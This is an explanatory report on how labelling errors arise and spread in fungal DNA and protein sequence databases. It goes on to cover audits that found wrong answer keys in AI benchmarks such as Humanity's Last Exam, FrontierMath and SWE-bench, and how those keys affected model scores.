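UNITE's organisers have recruited specialists to work through the records in groups. In January 2013, 28 participants met in Tartu, Estonia, and online to examine parts of a collection of about 300,000 sequences. Kõljalg and colleagues report about 5,300 changes, including 2,578 new or revised names. The participants also chose 1,860 reference sequences. Even so, only 3.5% of the 52,481 species hypotheses at the 2% setting then had a reference sequence chosen by an expert.

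A larger campaign began later that year at a symposium on plant diseases in Warsaw. The organisers invited experts on the fungi that cause them and searched 39 journals for sequences from type specimens. Nilsson, Hyde and colleagues count 31,954 changes:

| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| Host organism added | 14,478 |
| Country of origin added | 10,550 |
| Name added or revised | 5,135 |
| Reference sequence chosen | 1,368 |
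| Poor-quality or wrongly labelled ITS sequence excluded | 401 |
| Sequence moved out of the fungal kingdom | 22 |

The total is much larger than the number of errors the experts corrected, because more than three quarters of the changes added a host or a country and didn't correct a name. Knowing the host helps later users check whether a name fits, since closely related fungi may attack different plants. The 5,135 name changes also include vague labels that the experts made more specific, so the number of plainly wrong names among them is unknown.

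Chimeras made up a small part of the work. The campaign found 84, along with 279 poor-quality sequences. UNITE marks such sequences as compromised and leaves them out of its BLAST searches and downloads, though users can still look them up.

In 2014 UNITE's curators searched for chimeras more systematically, using a program that cuts each sequence into four pieces and checks whether the pieces best match different fungi. It flagged 5,414 of 376,840 sequences. The curators inspected all of these by hand and judged 724 to be clear chimeras and another 239 to be of poor quality. Most of the rest stayed in the database because the evidence against them was too weak. About a quarter of those came from groups in which several species share one part of the ITS but differ in another, which makes a genuine sequence look like a chimera. Roughly another quarter appeared to be natural hybrids.

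Including the 1,825 chimeras already on record, the known total was less than 1% of the collection, well below even the lower estimate for misnamed sequences. The true total may be higher. The program had caught 99.8% of artificial chimeras in a test, but these combined DNA from randomly chosen fungi. Real chimeras may more often combine DNA from close relatives, which is harder to tell apart.

### The errors UNITE inherits

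UNITE's method works best when a faulty sequence looks odd or its label conflicts with those around it. For example, a mould sequence labelled as a bolete will usually fall into a cluster of sequences labelled as moulds. In the release that Abarenkov and colleagues used, only 0.5% of species hypotheses contained labels from different phyla, the main divisions of the fungal kingdom. An expert can often resolve such a conflict at a glance.

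UNITE inherits a wrong name when no other name in the cluster conflicts with it, either because every record has that name or because only one record is named. Clustering also cannot separate species with identical ITS sequences.

A correction may also remove a wrong species name without supplying the right one. Participants in the 2013 workshop relabelled a misidentified *Hymenoscyphus albidus* as "*Hymenoscyphus* sp.", or with the name of a broader group if the mistake was more serious. This prevents later users from copying the wrong name.

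New imports undo some of the curators' work, and they regularly find that a tidy species hypothesis has gained tens or hundreds of sequences labelled "uncultured fungus". More than thirty studies had deposited sequences labelled only as fungi for the yeast *Vishniacozyma victoriae*, which Abarenkov and colleagues consider trivial to identify at least to genus. The collection has kept growing, and in September 2026 most of its clusters still had no species name.

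### NCBI's curated set

Submitters control their own records, but NCBI's curators can add annotations elsewhere without rewriting them. The curators select ITS sequences from the public archives, mainly those from type specimens, and re-annotate them in a separate collection, the RefSeq Targeted Loci ITS project. Since 2013, as Yahr and colleagues explain, they have also been able to go into NCBI's taxonomy database and mark already deposited material as coming from a type.

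A user who gets contradictory names from an ordinary BLAST search can repeat the search against this smaller set, which Abarenkov and colleagues expect to resolve most contradictions.

Coverage is the main weakness. In 2016 only 4,759 of the 32,431 named fungal species in the public archives had a type sequence that also met UNITE's quality checks for the ITS. Many older types no longer yield usable DNA, though laboratories have occasionally obtained it from specimens more than 200 years old. Yahr and colleagues report that even among fungi described in the ten years to 2009, more than 70% had no ITS sequence on deposit. The share of new species with a sequence later rose to 55%.

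## How does one wrong label spread to later records and studies?

Once a biologist deposits a sequence with a copied label, that record may become the closest match for the next sequence, so a single wrong label can pass along a chain of records. Biologists have studied these chains mostly in proteins, where the label describes what the molecule does rather than which species it came from. Laboratories can test a protein's function, so wrong protein labels are easier to prove than wrong names for fungi.

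### Traces of copying

Most copied labels look like labels that someone worked out independently. A shared spelling mistake suggests copying, because two people are unlikely to make the same one by chance. Promponas, Iliopoulos and Ouzounis (2015), in *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction*, found 99 protein records with "putative" misspelled as "putaitve" in their descriptions. Of these, 62 fell into eight families of similar proteins, as one would expect if software had copied the text from one similar protein's record to another.

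Six of the eight families came from one genome project on the mould *Aspergillus fumigatus*. Some of the repetition may therefore have occurred because one team's software pasted the same text many times, rather than because one laboratory copied another.

Promponas and colleagues also traced a more serious error from one fungus to others. In May 2010 a protein record appeared for *Metarhizium acridum*, a fungus that kills locusts. It seemed to show two proteins joined together: Nup75, which helps form the pores in a cell's nucleus, followed by aconitase, an enzyme that helps cells release energy. The team found no evidence that the fungus makes such a protein and suspected that its genome had been pieced together incorrectly.

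Between November 2012 and April 2014, four records from other fungi appeared that were described as aconitases. Their sequences resemble Nup75 instead. The most likely explanation is that software matched them to the first part of the *Metarhizium* record and copied a description that fits only the second part.

*Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations* (Jones, Brown and Baumann, 2007) describes an older case of a similar mistake, in which the name of an enzyme, IMP dehydrogenase, spread from one protein database to several others, including GenBank. Some of the proteins given this name lacked the enzyme's characteristic section and had only a different section that such enzymes often contain.

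A wrong species name is harder to trace in this way because two mycologists can independently mistake the same look-alike for the same species, and one laboratory may deposit ten sequences from a single misidentified fungus. Copying could explain why so many of GenBank's *Xylodon flaviporus* sequences share one invalid name, but a few prolific depositors could also have produced many of them.

### A model of copied errors

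In 2002 Walter Gilks, Benjamin Audit and three other researchers published a mathematical model of these chains. The model assumes that each new sequence takes the label of the closest sequence already in the database (Muralidharan, Fox and Pop, 2024, *The impact of transitive annotation on the training of taxonomic classifiers*). Audit describes the result on his research page, *Benjamin Audit*, as "a systematic deterioration of database quality".

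Three years later, the same group extended the model to databases with several levels and compared the quality of each level (Gilks, Audit and colleagues, 2005, *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases*). UniProt, a large protein database, has this structure. Curators check the records in one part, Swiss-Prot, by hand, while software labels the much larger part, TrEMBL.

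A simplified calculation, invented here for illustration and much cruder than the published models, shows how the deterioration can happen. Suppose new records arrive in rounds. In each round, a share *a* of the records comes from people who identify their organisms independently, and a fraction *u* of those identifications is wrong. Everyone else copies a label from the previous round. A copy of a wrong label is always wrong. A copy of a correct label is wrong with probability *v*, for instance because the closest match belongs to a different species. If *e* is the error rate in one round, the rate in the next is:

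next *e* = *au* + (1 − *a*)[*e* + (1 − *e*)*v*]

The rate stops changing when both sides are equal, which happens at:

long-run *e* = (*au* + (1 − *a*)*v*) ÷ (*a* + (1 − *a*)*v*)

Suppose 5% of independent identifications are wrong (*u* = 0.05), copying adds a new error 2% of the time (*v* = 0.02), and everyone in the first round identified their organisms independently.

| Share identified independently | Error rate at the start | After one round of copying | After ten rounds | Long run |
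|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 6.5% | 11% | 12% |
| 5% | 5% | 6.8% | 18% | 31% |

The error rate rises because each round adds new errors while later copies preserve the old ones. If copiers never made new mistakes, the rate would stay at 5%. Only independent identifications dilute the errors, so the rate climbs higher when there are fewer of these identifications.

Which records people copy from also matters. If they copied only from independently identified records, the error rate would never rise above its level after one round, 6.5% or 6.8%, because no chain of copying could be longer than one step. This is a reason to search a small, well-checked collection first, such as NCBI's set of sequences from type specimens.

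The error rate could take a very long time to reach these long-run figures. If copiers were equally likely to match any record in the database, however old, the early records would keep the rate low. After the database had grown a thousandfold, its error rate would be about 10% in the first case and 15% in the second. The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects a record.

*Clustering the annotation space of proteins* mentions an analysis suggesting that errors may spread at an exponential rate as databases grow. This is not necessarily worse than the figures above, because the number of errors can grow exponentially while the error rate stays the same. For example, if a database doubles in size every two years at a constant error rate, the number of errors also doubles every two years.

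### Wrong functions in enzyme databases

Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, measured error rates in hand-checked and automatically labelled databases. They studied enzymes because biochemists can define an enzyme's function precisely, by the reaction it speeds up. They chose 37 enzyme families already studied in detail in laboratories, and collected 7,255 sequences that four databases assigned to those families.

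The team counted a label as wrong if the sequence failed any of four checks. The sequence had to resemble the superfamily, a broad group of related enzymes, and then the particular family within it. It also needed the amino acids on which the reaction depends and a similarity score above that family's cut-off.

Swiss-Prot had error rates close to 0% for most families. Average error rates in the other three databases (TrEMBL, GenBank's protein collection and the pathway database KEGG) ranged from about 5% to 63%, depending on the superfamily. For 10 of the 37 families, more than 80% of the labels in at least one database were wrong.

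The three databases often had nearly the same error rate, such as 24%, 22% and 22% in one superfamily. Schnoes and colleagues explain that the databases share many identical sequences with identical labels. A user who finds the same function listed in all three may therefore not have three independent judgements.

Almost none of the sequences deposited in GenBank in 1993 had a wrong label, compared with about 40% of those deposited in 2005. Wrong labels copied from record to record would produce a rise like this, but new mistakes may also have become more common, because genome projects were depositing more and more proteins that nobody had studied.

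The kinds of error suggest that new mistakes were important. Of the wrong labels, 85% gave a more specific function than the evidence supported. Typically, the label had the right superfamily but the wrong family. Software can introduce such an error by copying a correct label to a sequence that is too distantly related, which corresponds to *v* in the calculation above. Later records can then inherit the error.

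In a blind test, the team's method correctly classified 26 of 27 proteins whose functions laboratories had established after the initial analysis. The researchers also went back to a random sample of 111 wrong GenBank labels. Three had been corrected, one had been removed, and the other 107 (96%) were unchanged, so the assumption that nobody corrects records was nearly right for these enzymes.

Swiss-Prot's low error rate shows how much curators can achieve. Pop and colleagues cite a 2017 count in which experiments supported only about 7,000 of 214,000 enzyme labels (3.3%) in UniProt. Muralidharan and colleagues attribute what appears to be the same count to Swiss-Prot. With that percentage and the same *u* and *v*, the long-run error rate in the illustration would be 40%. Swiss-Prot's error rate in the 37 families was far lower, presumably because its curators check computer predictions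 against other evidence before accepting them.

Curators still miss some errors. Swiss-Prot and GenBank both listed a soybean protein as the enzyme glyoxalase I, although a published study had already shown that it was a glutathione transferase. The same study had also found that another gene encodes the real glyoxalase I.

### One enzyme class in the laboratory

In *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, Rembeza and Engqvist (2021) tested the labels in one class of enzymes, the S-2-hydroxyacid oxidases (EC 1.1.3.15), by making the proteins. In 2017, the enzyme database BRENDA listed 1,058 different sequences in this class. Only 17 had experimental support, and 14 of those came from organisms such as plants and animals, whereas more than 90% of the class was bacterial. Most of the labels therefore depended on comparisons between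 very different organisms.

Rembeza and Engqvist selected 122 sequences and inserted the genes into bacteria, which produced 65 of the proteins in a usable form. Of these, 24 had the section found in every previously confirmed enzyme of the class, and 14 of the 24 worked as expected. The other 41 lacked this section, and six of them acted on only one of the six acids in the test, which is unusual for the class. Further tests showed that several proteins were better suited to other reactions, and the researchers confirmed four alternative functions in total.

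Researchers concluded that at least 78% of the sequences in one class of proteins had the wrong label, because 78% lacked the usual section. They extrapolated this figure from 41 proteins, some of which showed no activity. An inactive protein may have the wrong label, or it may have folded badly in the laboratory.

By 2019 the class had grown to 1,659 sequences, but 11 fewer had the usual section, and 87% now lacked it. Almost all the growth came from sequences like those that had failed the test, as one would expect if software kept copying the old errors. *Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN* describes a later check in which a different prediction program did not assign the expected label to 86% of the 2017 sequences and 90% of the 2019 ones. That supports the laboratory results, although the program could also have missed some genuine members of the class.

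Rembeza and Engqvist suggest that the errors may have started when the scientists who discovered one of the misplaced enzymes mistook it for an oxidase. That mistake put the enzyme in this class, and similar proteins may then have been assigned to the class because they resembled it. For all four alternative functions, the team found published papers that described related proteins with the same activity. Only one of these papers had led to a corrected label in UniProt.

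The 78% figure is not typical of enzymes. Across all of BRENDA, nearly 18% of sequences were less than 25% identical to the closest tested enzyme with the same label. That is too little similarity to copy a function with confidence, but some of those labels may still be right.

### Are copied labels less reliable than others?

Jones and colleagues compared copied labels with other labels in the same database, which the enzyme studies did not do. The labels came from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for describing what genes and proteins do. Curators had assigned all the labels, and a code beside each one showed whether they had based it on similarity to another sequence.

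Nobody had a set of correct answers for these labels, so the team estimated the error rate indirectly, by adding errors on purpose. The researchers first used BLAST to match each sequence with similar ones. For each match they calculated a precision:

precision = (labels that the two sequences share) ÷ (labels on the matched sequence)

Jones and colleagues then inserted random errors into the labels and measured how far precision fell, repeating this 100 times at each error rate from 2% to 40%. Average precision fell in an almost perfectly straight line as the error rate rose. If they could work out what precision would be in a database without errors, they could extend the line back to that point and find how many errors the real database already contained.

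For labels that curators had not based on similarity, precision was 0.758 before the team added any errors, and it fell by 0.706 for every 100 percentage points of added error. The team had two estimates of the error-free precision, 0.882 and 0.851:

(0.882 − 0.758) ÷ 0.706 = 18%

(0.851 − 0.758) ÷ 0.706 = 13%

For labels based on similarity, the same calculation gave a much higher error rate:

(0.442 − 0.305) ÷ 0.282 = 49%

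The error-free precision is the weak point, because nobody can observe it. One estimate assumes that any two sequences that share at least one label would agree completely if there were no errors. The other assumes that labels from Swiss-Prot's curators are always right. Even so, the estimated error-free precision for copied labels would have to be about 0.09 too high for their true error rate to be only 18%, and the two estimates differ by only 0.001.

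Copying may not explain the whole difference. Curators are more likely to rely on similarity when nobody has studied a protein directly, and such proteins may be harder to label by any method. The team also accepted only exact matches, so it counted labels that were correct but too general as errors.

### Why it is hard to find the copies

Goudey, Geard and colleagues (2022), in *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network*, suggest treating all sequence records as one network that spans many databases. Two records are linked if one exists because of the other, as when a DNA record in GenBank gives rise to a protein record elsewhere, if one takes its label from the other, or if they have similar sequences or come from similar organisms.

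A single submission can lead to records in several databases. Suppose a laboratory deposits a fungal gene in GenBank and bases its description of the gene's function on a similar record. GenBank's protein collection gains a record with that description, and so does TrEMBL. NCBI may also select the sequence for RefSeq, its curated collection, and write a new description. Other laboratories may then use any of these records to label their own sequences. If the first description was wrong, someone would have to correct it separately in several places, and GenBank normally changes its copy only at the submitter's request.

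To correct every copy of a wrong label, curators would need to know which records had copied it. Databases often don't store this part of a record's provenance, or history. A curator who corrects one record can search for similar sequences with the same label, but the search will also find labels that other people established independently. Changing all of them could replace correct labels with wrong ones.

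Pop and colleagues argue that when a computer produces a label, the record should say so and list the entries the computer used. Users could then withdraw the label if one of those entries turned out to be wrong. UniProt and GenBank let submitters state what kind of evidence supports a label, but the databases have no easy way to check these statements.

*Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* shows how a traceable source can help researchers find a wrong label. The researchers' program for predicting enzyme functions disagreed with the database about one protein. The program had relied on a similar protein, whose record cited a publication. When the researchers read the publication, they discovered that the second protein's label was wrong. After they corrected it, the program agreed with the database's record for the first protein, which had been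 correct.

### What happens to later studies

A wrong label can also mislead researchers who never copy it. *Correction of GenBank's taxonomic entry error raises a new issue* examines four mitochondrial genomes that GenBank listed under *Neosalanx taihuensis*, a small East Asian icefish. (Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy, have their own DNA.) The four genomes differed from one another by 7.01% on average. Without the newest, deposited in 2020, the average fell to 0.24%, which is normal for a single species of fish.

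One gene in the odd genome differed by almost 19% from that of *N. taihuensis* but by only 0.12% from that of a related species, *N. jordani*. The depositors had evidently sequenced the wrong fish. Anyone who used all four genomes would have greatly overestimated how much the species varies, or might have concluded that it was two species. The paper warns that such errors spread quickly through the literature, but it doesn't name a study that reached a wrong conclusion because of this genome.

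In *Megabarcoding dark taxa*, Vihavainen, Kiljunen and colleagues (2025) measured the damage more directly. They sequenced 9,120 Finnish scuttle flies and named them with BOLD, a reference database of DNA barcodes used mainly for animals. They left out the largest genus because its species are so hard to tell apart, and identified the remaining 843 flies again from their anatomy. One genus has no identification key for females, so the team matched the females' DNA to that of males it had already identified.

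BOLD's names matched the team's in only 68% of cases. The researchers then re-examined the reference specimens behind the conflicting names, found many misidentifications and corrected them. When they compared the names again, all the names matched.

The rise from 68% to 100% shows that the barcode could tell these flies apart and that most of the failures came from the reference database. It doesn't show that BOLD would now identify every new batch correctly, because the team used the same 843 flies to find the errors and to measure the improvement. Some of the failures may also have had causes other than wrong names, since 45 of the flies at first had no match close enough for a species name.

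The most common species, *Phora pubipes*, made up 15% of the flies, so a wrong name for that species alone would have lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points. The initial failure rate of 32% therefore does not mean that 32% of BOLD's records were wrong.

Muralidharan and colleagues tested how far the effects of one record can reach. They used the RDP Classifier, a program that learns to name sequences from labelled examples, to name bacterial sequences from a study of childhood diarrhoea. They then added one of these sequences to the examples under the name the program had assigned, and retrained it. This imitates what happens when a laboratory deposits a computer-named sequence and the program's developers later add it to their examples.

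They did this separately for 995 sequences. The median addition changed the names of only three other sequences, but the average was more than 230 because a few additions had very large effects, including one that changed 11,594 names. In another test, the team added an artificial sequence that lay between two groups of bacteria, *Allisonella* and *Dialister*. The program then moved 1,596 of the 1,811 sequences it had called *Dialister* to *Allisonella*.

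The team did not check which names were correct, so these figures measure instability rather than error. Adding a sequence tended to have a larger effect when the program had few examples of the group or when the new sequence lay close to the boundary with another group. Many groups of fungi have few reference sequences, so fungal classifiers may be vulnerable in the same way, although the team tested only bacteria.

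### Has the overall damage been limited?

Pop and colleagues write that the impact of database errors on computational biology "appears to have been limited". They suggest that errors may cancel each other out, the volume of data may outweigh them, or careful researchers may catch them in follow-up work. They add that such checks are expensive and that few people have tried to measure the errors systematically.

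Random errors can cancel out, but copied errors tend to repeat the same mistake. If ten laboratories identify a mushroom independently, those that get it wrong may choose different names, and the right name may still be the most common. If the first laboratory gets it wrong and the other nine copy it, all ten records give the same wrong name. Some errors also bias results in one direction. For example, adding the wrong fish to a species' records almost always makes the species look more variable.

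More data helps when most of it is right. In the animal clusters that Leray and colleagues examined, the most common label was usually right, so a few wrong records would seldom have outnumbered the rest. More data doesn't help in groups like EC 1.1.3.15, where new records raised the share of doubtful labels from 78% to 87%. The RDP Classifier experiment fits both patterns, since most additions made almost no difference and a few changed thousands of names.

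Careful follow-up work protects some studies. The Finnish team would have published many wrong names if it had trusted BOLD, and the Swiss forest survey would have reported rare species that were not there. But this work requires experts with enough time, and it does not always improve the database. Pop and colleagues themselves describe a group of enzymes that were assigned the wrong function in the 1990s and kept it in databases and papers for more than 20 years.

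Many wrong labels are close to the truth. *More Than 1,001 Problems with Protein Domain Databases* points out that most of the errors Schnoes and colleagues found were mix-ups between related enzymes, and that the labels still gave the right overall function. Such errors are tolerable for a researcher who wants to know roughly what kinds of enzyme a soil sample contains, but not for a company looking for an enzyme that carries out one particular reaction.

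The claim of limited damage is therefore most convincing for broad surveys, and weaker for studies that depend on a single name or function. Goudey and colleagues cite cases in which bad records led researchers to identify the wrong pathogen or wrongly conclude that genes had moved between species. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens. Most known cases were found because someone checked a surprising result, and researchers are much less likely to check a wrong label that gives an expected result.

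## How many answers in AI benchmarks are wrong, and does it change the results?

Audits of AI benchmarks have found faults in anywhere from 0.15% of items, in a set of handwritten digits, to 42%, in a set of advanced mathematics problems. Some of the highest rates are in the hard benchmarks that developers use to compare their strongest models. Correcting two of these benchmarks raised every model's score but left their ranking largely unchanged. Rankings are less reliable when only some of the models reproduce the errors in the answer key.

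### Two early audits

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. They used trained models to predict each item's label and flagged the items whose stored labels looked most doubtful. Five paid online workers then checked each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where they checked only a sample. The team counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

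On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% in QuickDraw, a collection of quick sketches. In ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, it was 5.8%, or 2,916 of 50,000 labels. The true rates may be higher, because nobody checked the items that the models did not flag.

Not all of these labels were clearly wrong. For ImageNet, a majority of workers agreed on one replacement in only 1,428 of the 2,916 cases. In another 597 they said both the stored label and the suggested one applied, and in the rest they said neither did or could not agree. The clearly wrong share was smaller in a set of 25,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative, where 725 labels failed the test but a majority preferred the opposite label for only 173. Counting only those 173 would cut the error rate from 2.9% to 0.7%.

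Gema and colleagues later audited MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that developers long used to compare language models. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2025), they estimated that 6.49% of its questions contained an error.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a much harder benchmark of 2,500 questions, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected from specialists in many fields. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, checked the chemistry and biology questions with a team of experts. It found that peer-reviewed evidence directly conflicted with 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the answers to the text-only questions, according to the LessWrong post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*.

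One question asks how long a single-dose ampule of medicine can be used after someone opens it in a sterile environment. The benchmark's answer is one hour. FutureHouse read the US standard as allowing an hour only for vials, and an independent expert agreed that an ampule's contents must be used immediately.

Other cases are more debatable. The answer key gives oganesson, of which scientists have only ever made five atoms, as the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, may be too reactive to call noble, and does not appear in published figures for the Earth's noble gases.

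The organisers responded with their own review, reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health, and with 15.4% across the whole benchmark. When one expert's disagreement was enough to reject an answer, the 18% rose to 25%, close to the bottom of FutureHouse's range. Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore come from how many experts had to disagree before an answer was rejected.

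In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question, its stored answer and its explanation. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. The team kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

The share of stored answers that were wrong may be lower than 73%, because some revisions corrected only the explanation, which has no effect on scores. The uncertain group also includes questions from subjects such as the humanities, where the team saw no reliable way to settle the answer.

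The team's test scores allow a rough estimate of the faults that did matter. Zhai and colleagues scored seven models on the text-only questions before and after the revision. They also scored them separately on the questions where they had changed the wording or the answer. If nothing else changed, a model's gain on the full set should equal its gain on the changed questions multiplied by their share of the set. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, that share is:

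7.78 ÷ 29.94 = 26%

The figure is also 26% for four of the other six models, and it is 24% and 29% for the remaining two. The team therefore seems to have changed about a quarter of the text-only questions in ways that could affect scores. Some of these changes only repaired garbled notation, so the share of plainly wrong answers is lower.

The correct answer can also depend on how one reads the question. In one technique, a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. One benchmark question is how often the drafts would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The question writer's answer was slightly less than always, because chips round numbers differently in the two steps. The revised answer is always, which is right in theory but not necessarily on real hardware.

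### FrontierMath

The research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath with more than 60 mathematicians. Its problems typically take a specialist hours or days to solve, and a program can check the answers. When the benchmark launched, Besiroglu, Glazer and Olsson reported in *FrontierMath* (2024) that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems.

The original estimate of FrontierMath's error rate turned out to be far too low. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gave that estimate as 7% and assumed 10% to be cautious, although Epoch then knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems. In May 2026, Epoch announced in a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid.

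Human reviewers then checked the problems, and the total rose again. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones in the version released in June 2026, or 147 (42%) of the original 350.

Bad luck in choosing the sample cannot explain the early estimate. If 42% of the problems were already faulty in 2024 and the second reviewers checked only 20 of them, the chance of finding at most one faulty problem in the sample would have been about 0.03%, and even lower with a larger sample. Unless the problems added later were much worse, the reviewers must have missed most of the errors in their sample. A reviewer who follows the writer's solution and finds it plausible can easily overlook a mistake that someone solving the problem from scratch would notice.

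### When the answer key is a program

In coding benchmarks, the answer key is usually a set of tests that run a model's code and check what it does. The tasks in SWE-bench come from real software projects. A model receives a bug description and the code from before the bug was fixed, and it passes if its own fix satisfies a set of hidden tests. The project's programmers wrote most of these tests to check their own fix, not every fix that would work.

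In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 of the better ones as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of those 500 tasks were still faulty.

OpenAI later audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). That is at least 16% of the full 500, since the other 362 were not audited.

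The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular way of writing the fix. In one task, the tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the task description. A programmer who fixed the bug but chose a different name would fail. In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for things the description did not mention. One description covers a single bug, but the original programmers fixed three at once, and the tests check all three.

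OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The next day, a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an AI-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks from it. The most common problem was tests that were too lenient. One task asks for a way to register users without an e-mail address, but both of its tests supply an address. In another task, the tests require the program to treat "is not one of" as if it meant "is one of", because the project's programmers had made that mistake and only corrected it later.

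OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI put the rate at about 30% in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

### Why the rates differ

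| Benchmark | Auditor | Share faulty | What counted as a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten older test sets | Northcutt and colleagues | At least 3.3% on average | Labels that fewer than three of five workers accepted |
| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | FutureHouse | 29% | Answers that conflict with published evidence |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology, chemistry and health | Phan and colleagues | About 18% | Answers that experts disagreed with |
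| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | 42% | Problems that Epoch corrected or removed |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | At least 16% | Faulty tests or task descriptions |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI | About 30% | Faulty tests or task descriptions, including lenient tests |

Hard questions are harder to check, but difficulty doesn't fully explain the errors. Almost anyone can spot a handwritten 7 labelled 1, while few people can check a research-level problem in algebraic geometry. Yet QuickDraw's sketches are easy to look at, and about 10% of their labels failed checking. Northcutt and colleagues found that datasets carefully checked by people generally had fewer errors than those that relied more on automated collection. In FrontierMath, Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in the hardest tier (38%) and 128 of the other 300 (43%).

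Reviewers also had very different amounts of time. Those for Humanity's Last Exam did not have to verify an explanation in full if that would take more than five minutes. Five minutes is enough to spot a badly worded question, but seldom enough to find a mistake in a specialist's reasoning. The mycologists who re-examined the surprising finds from the Swiss forest needed nearly two months for about 20 names.

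The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam offered prizes for good questions and accepted only questions that leading AI models got wrong. FutureHouse blames this incentive for many of the exam's errors, because it encouraged trick questions that confused even their writers and reviewers.

The rule would raise the error rate even if every writer were careful, because a question with a wrong answer key is very likely to "defeat" a model that answers correctly. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and the models correctly answer 90% of the other 950. The filter then keeps only 95 sound questions. If no model reproduces the wrong answers, it also keeps all 50 faulty ones:

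50 ÷ (95 + 50) = 34%

The filter has raised the error rate from 5% among the submissions to 34% in the benchmark. If the models could answer only half of the sound questions, the filter would keep the other 475, and the error rate would be about 10%. Using better models for filtering therefore leaves a larger share of errors among the remaining questions, unless reviewers remove the errors.

The same effect explains why OpenAI found such a high share of faulty tasks, 59.4%, among those that o3 kept failing. That figure applies only to the often-failed tasks, not to the whole benchmark. Mycologists who audit only genera with confused names get high error rates for a similar reason.

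Finally, later auditors had better tools. OpenAI notes that AI models can now inspect tasks, tests and failed attempts in depth, which used to cost too much. Some of the apparent rise in error rates since 2021 may therefore come from more thorough searching.

### What wrong keys do to scores

If 10% of a benchmark's keys are wrong and every question has one right answer, a model that answers everything correctly scores 90%. More generally:

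score = (1 − *w*)*a* + *wr*

Here *w* is the share of answer keys that are wrong, *a* is the share of correctly keyed questions that the model answers correctly, and *r* is the share of wrong keys that the model's answers match. For a perfect model, *a* is 1 and *r* is 0. A reader who does not know about the wrong keys will attribute the missing 10 points to the model.

Something like this probably happened with FrontierMath. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled more than 100 runs of various models on 290 of the problems in the lower three tiers. The models had solved 57% of them at least once, and Epoch estimated that many more runs would not raise this above 70%. After allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, it concluded that about 20% were probably too hard for the models of the time.

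Epoch later corrected or removed 43% of the problems in those tiers, leaving 57% untouched. The models had also solved exactly 57%, which must be partly luck, since a model can sometimes produce the expected answer to a badly worded problem. But errors in the benchmark probably explain a good part of what looked like the limit of the models' ability.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model scored higher on the corrected version. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on the lower tiers and 88% on the top one. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, which a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing, so a match is good evidence that the stored answer is right. Unless Fable 5 made the same mistakes as the problem writers, no more than about 13% of the revised problems can still have wrong stored answers.

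Zhai and colleagues' revision of Humanity's Last Exam raised the seven models' scores by 8 to 12 points on the full set and by 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. The models also looked less overconfident, because they had often assigned high confidence to answers that were wrong according to the original key.

Part of the gain could be an artefact, since the auditors consulted AI models while revising the answer key. If they sometimes accepted a model's wrong answer, scores would rise without the key becoming more accurate. Human experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

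Faulty answer keys can also make scores too high. A lenient test passes code that only partly works, and even a sound test may not check things that matter to the software's maintainers. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written repairs for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have accepted the repairs at a rate about 24 percentage points below the models' benchmark scores.

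The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written repairs that the projects had adopted, and METR had already adjusted for this strictness. The gap still doesn't measure wrong keys alone, because the maintainers could also reject a working repair for badly written code, which the tests were never meant to detect.

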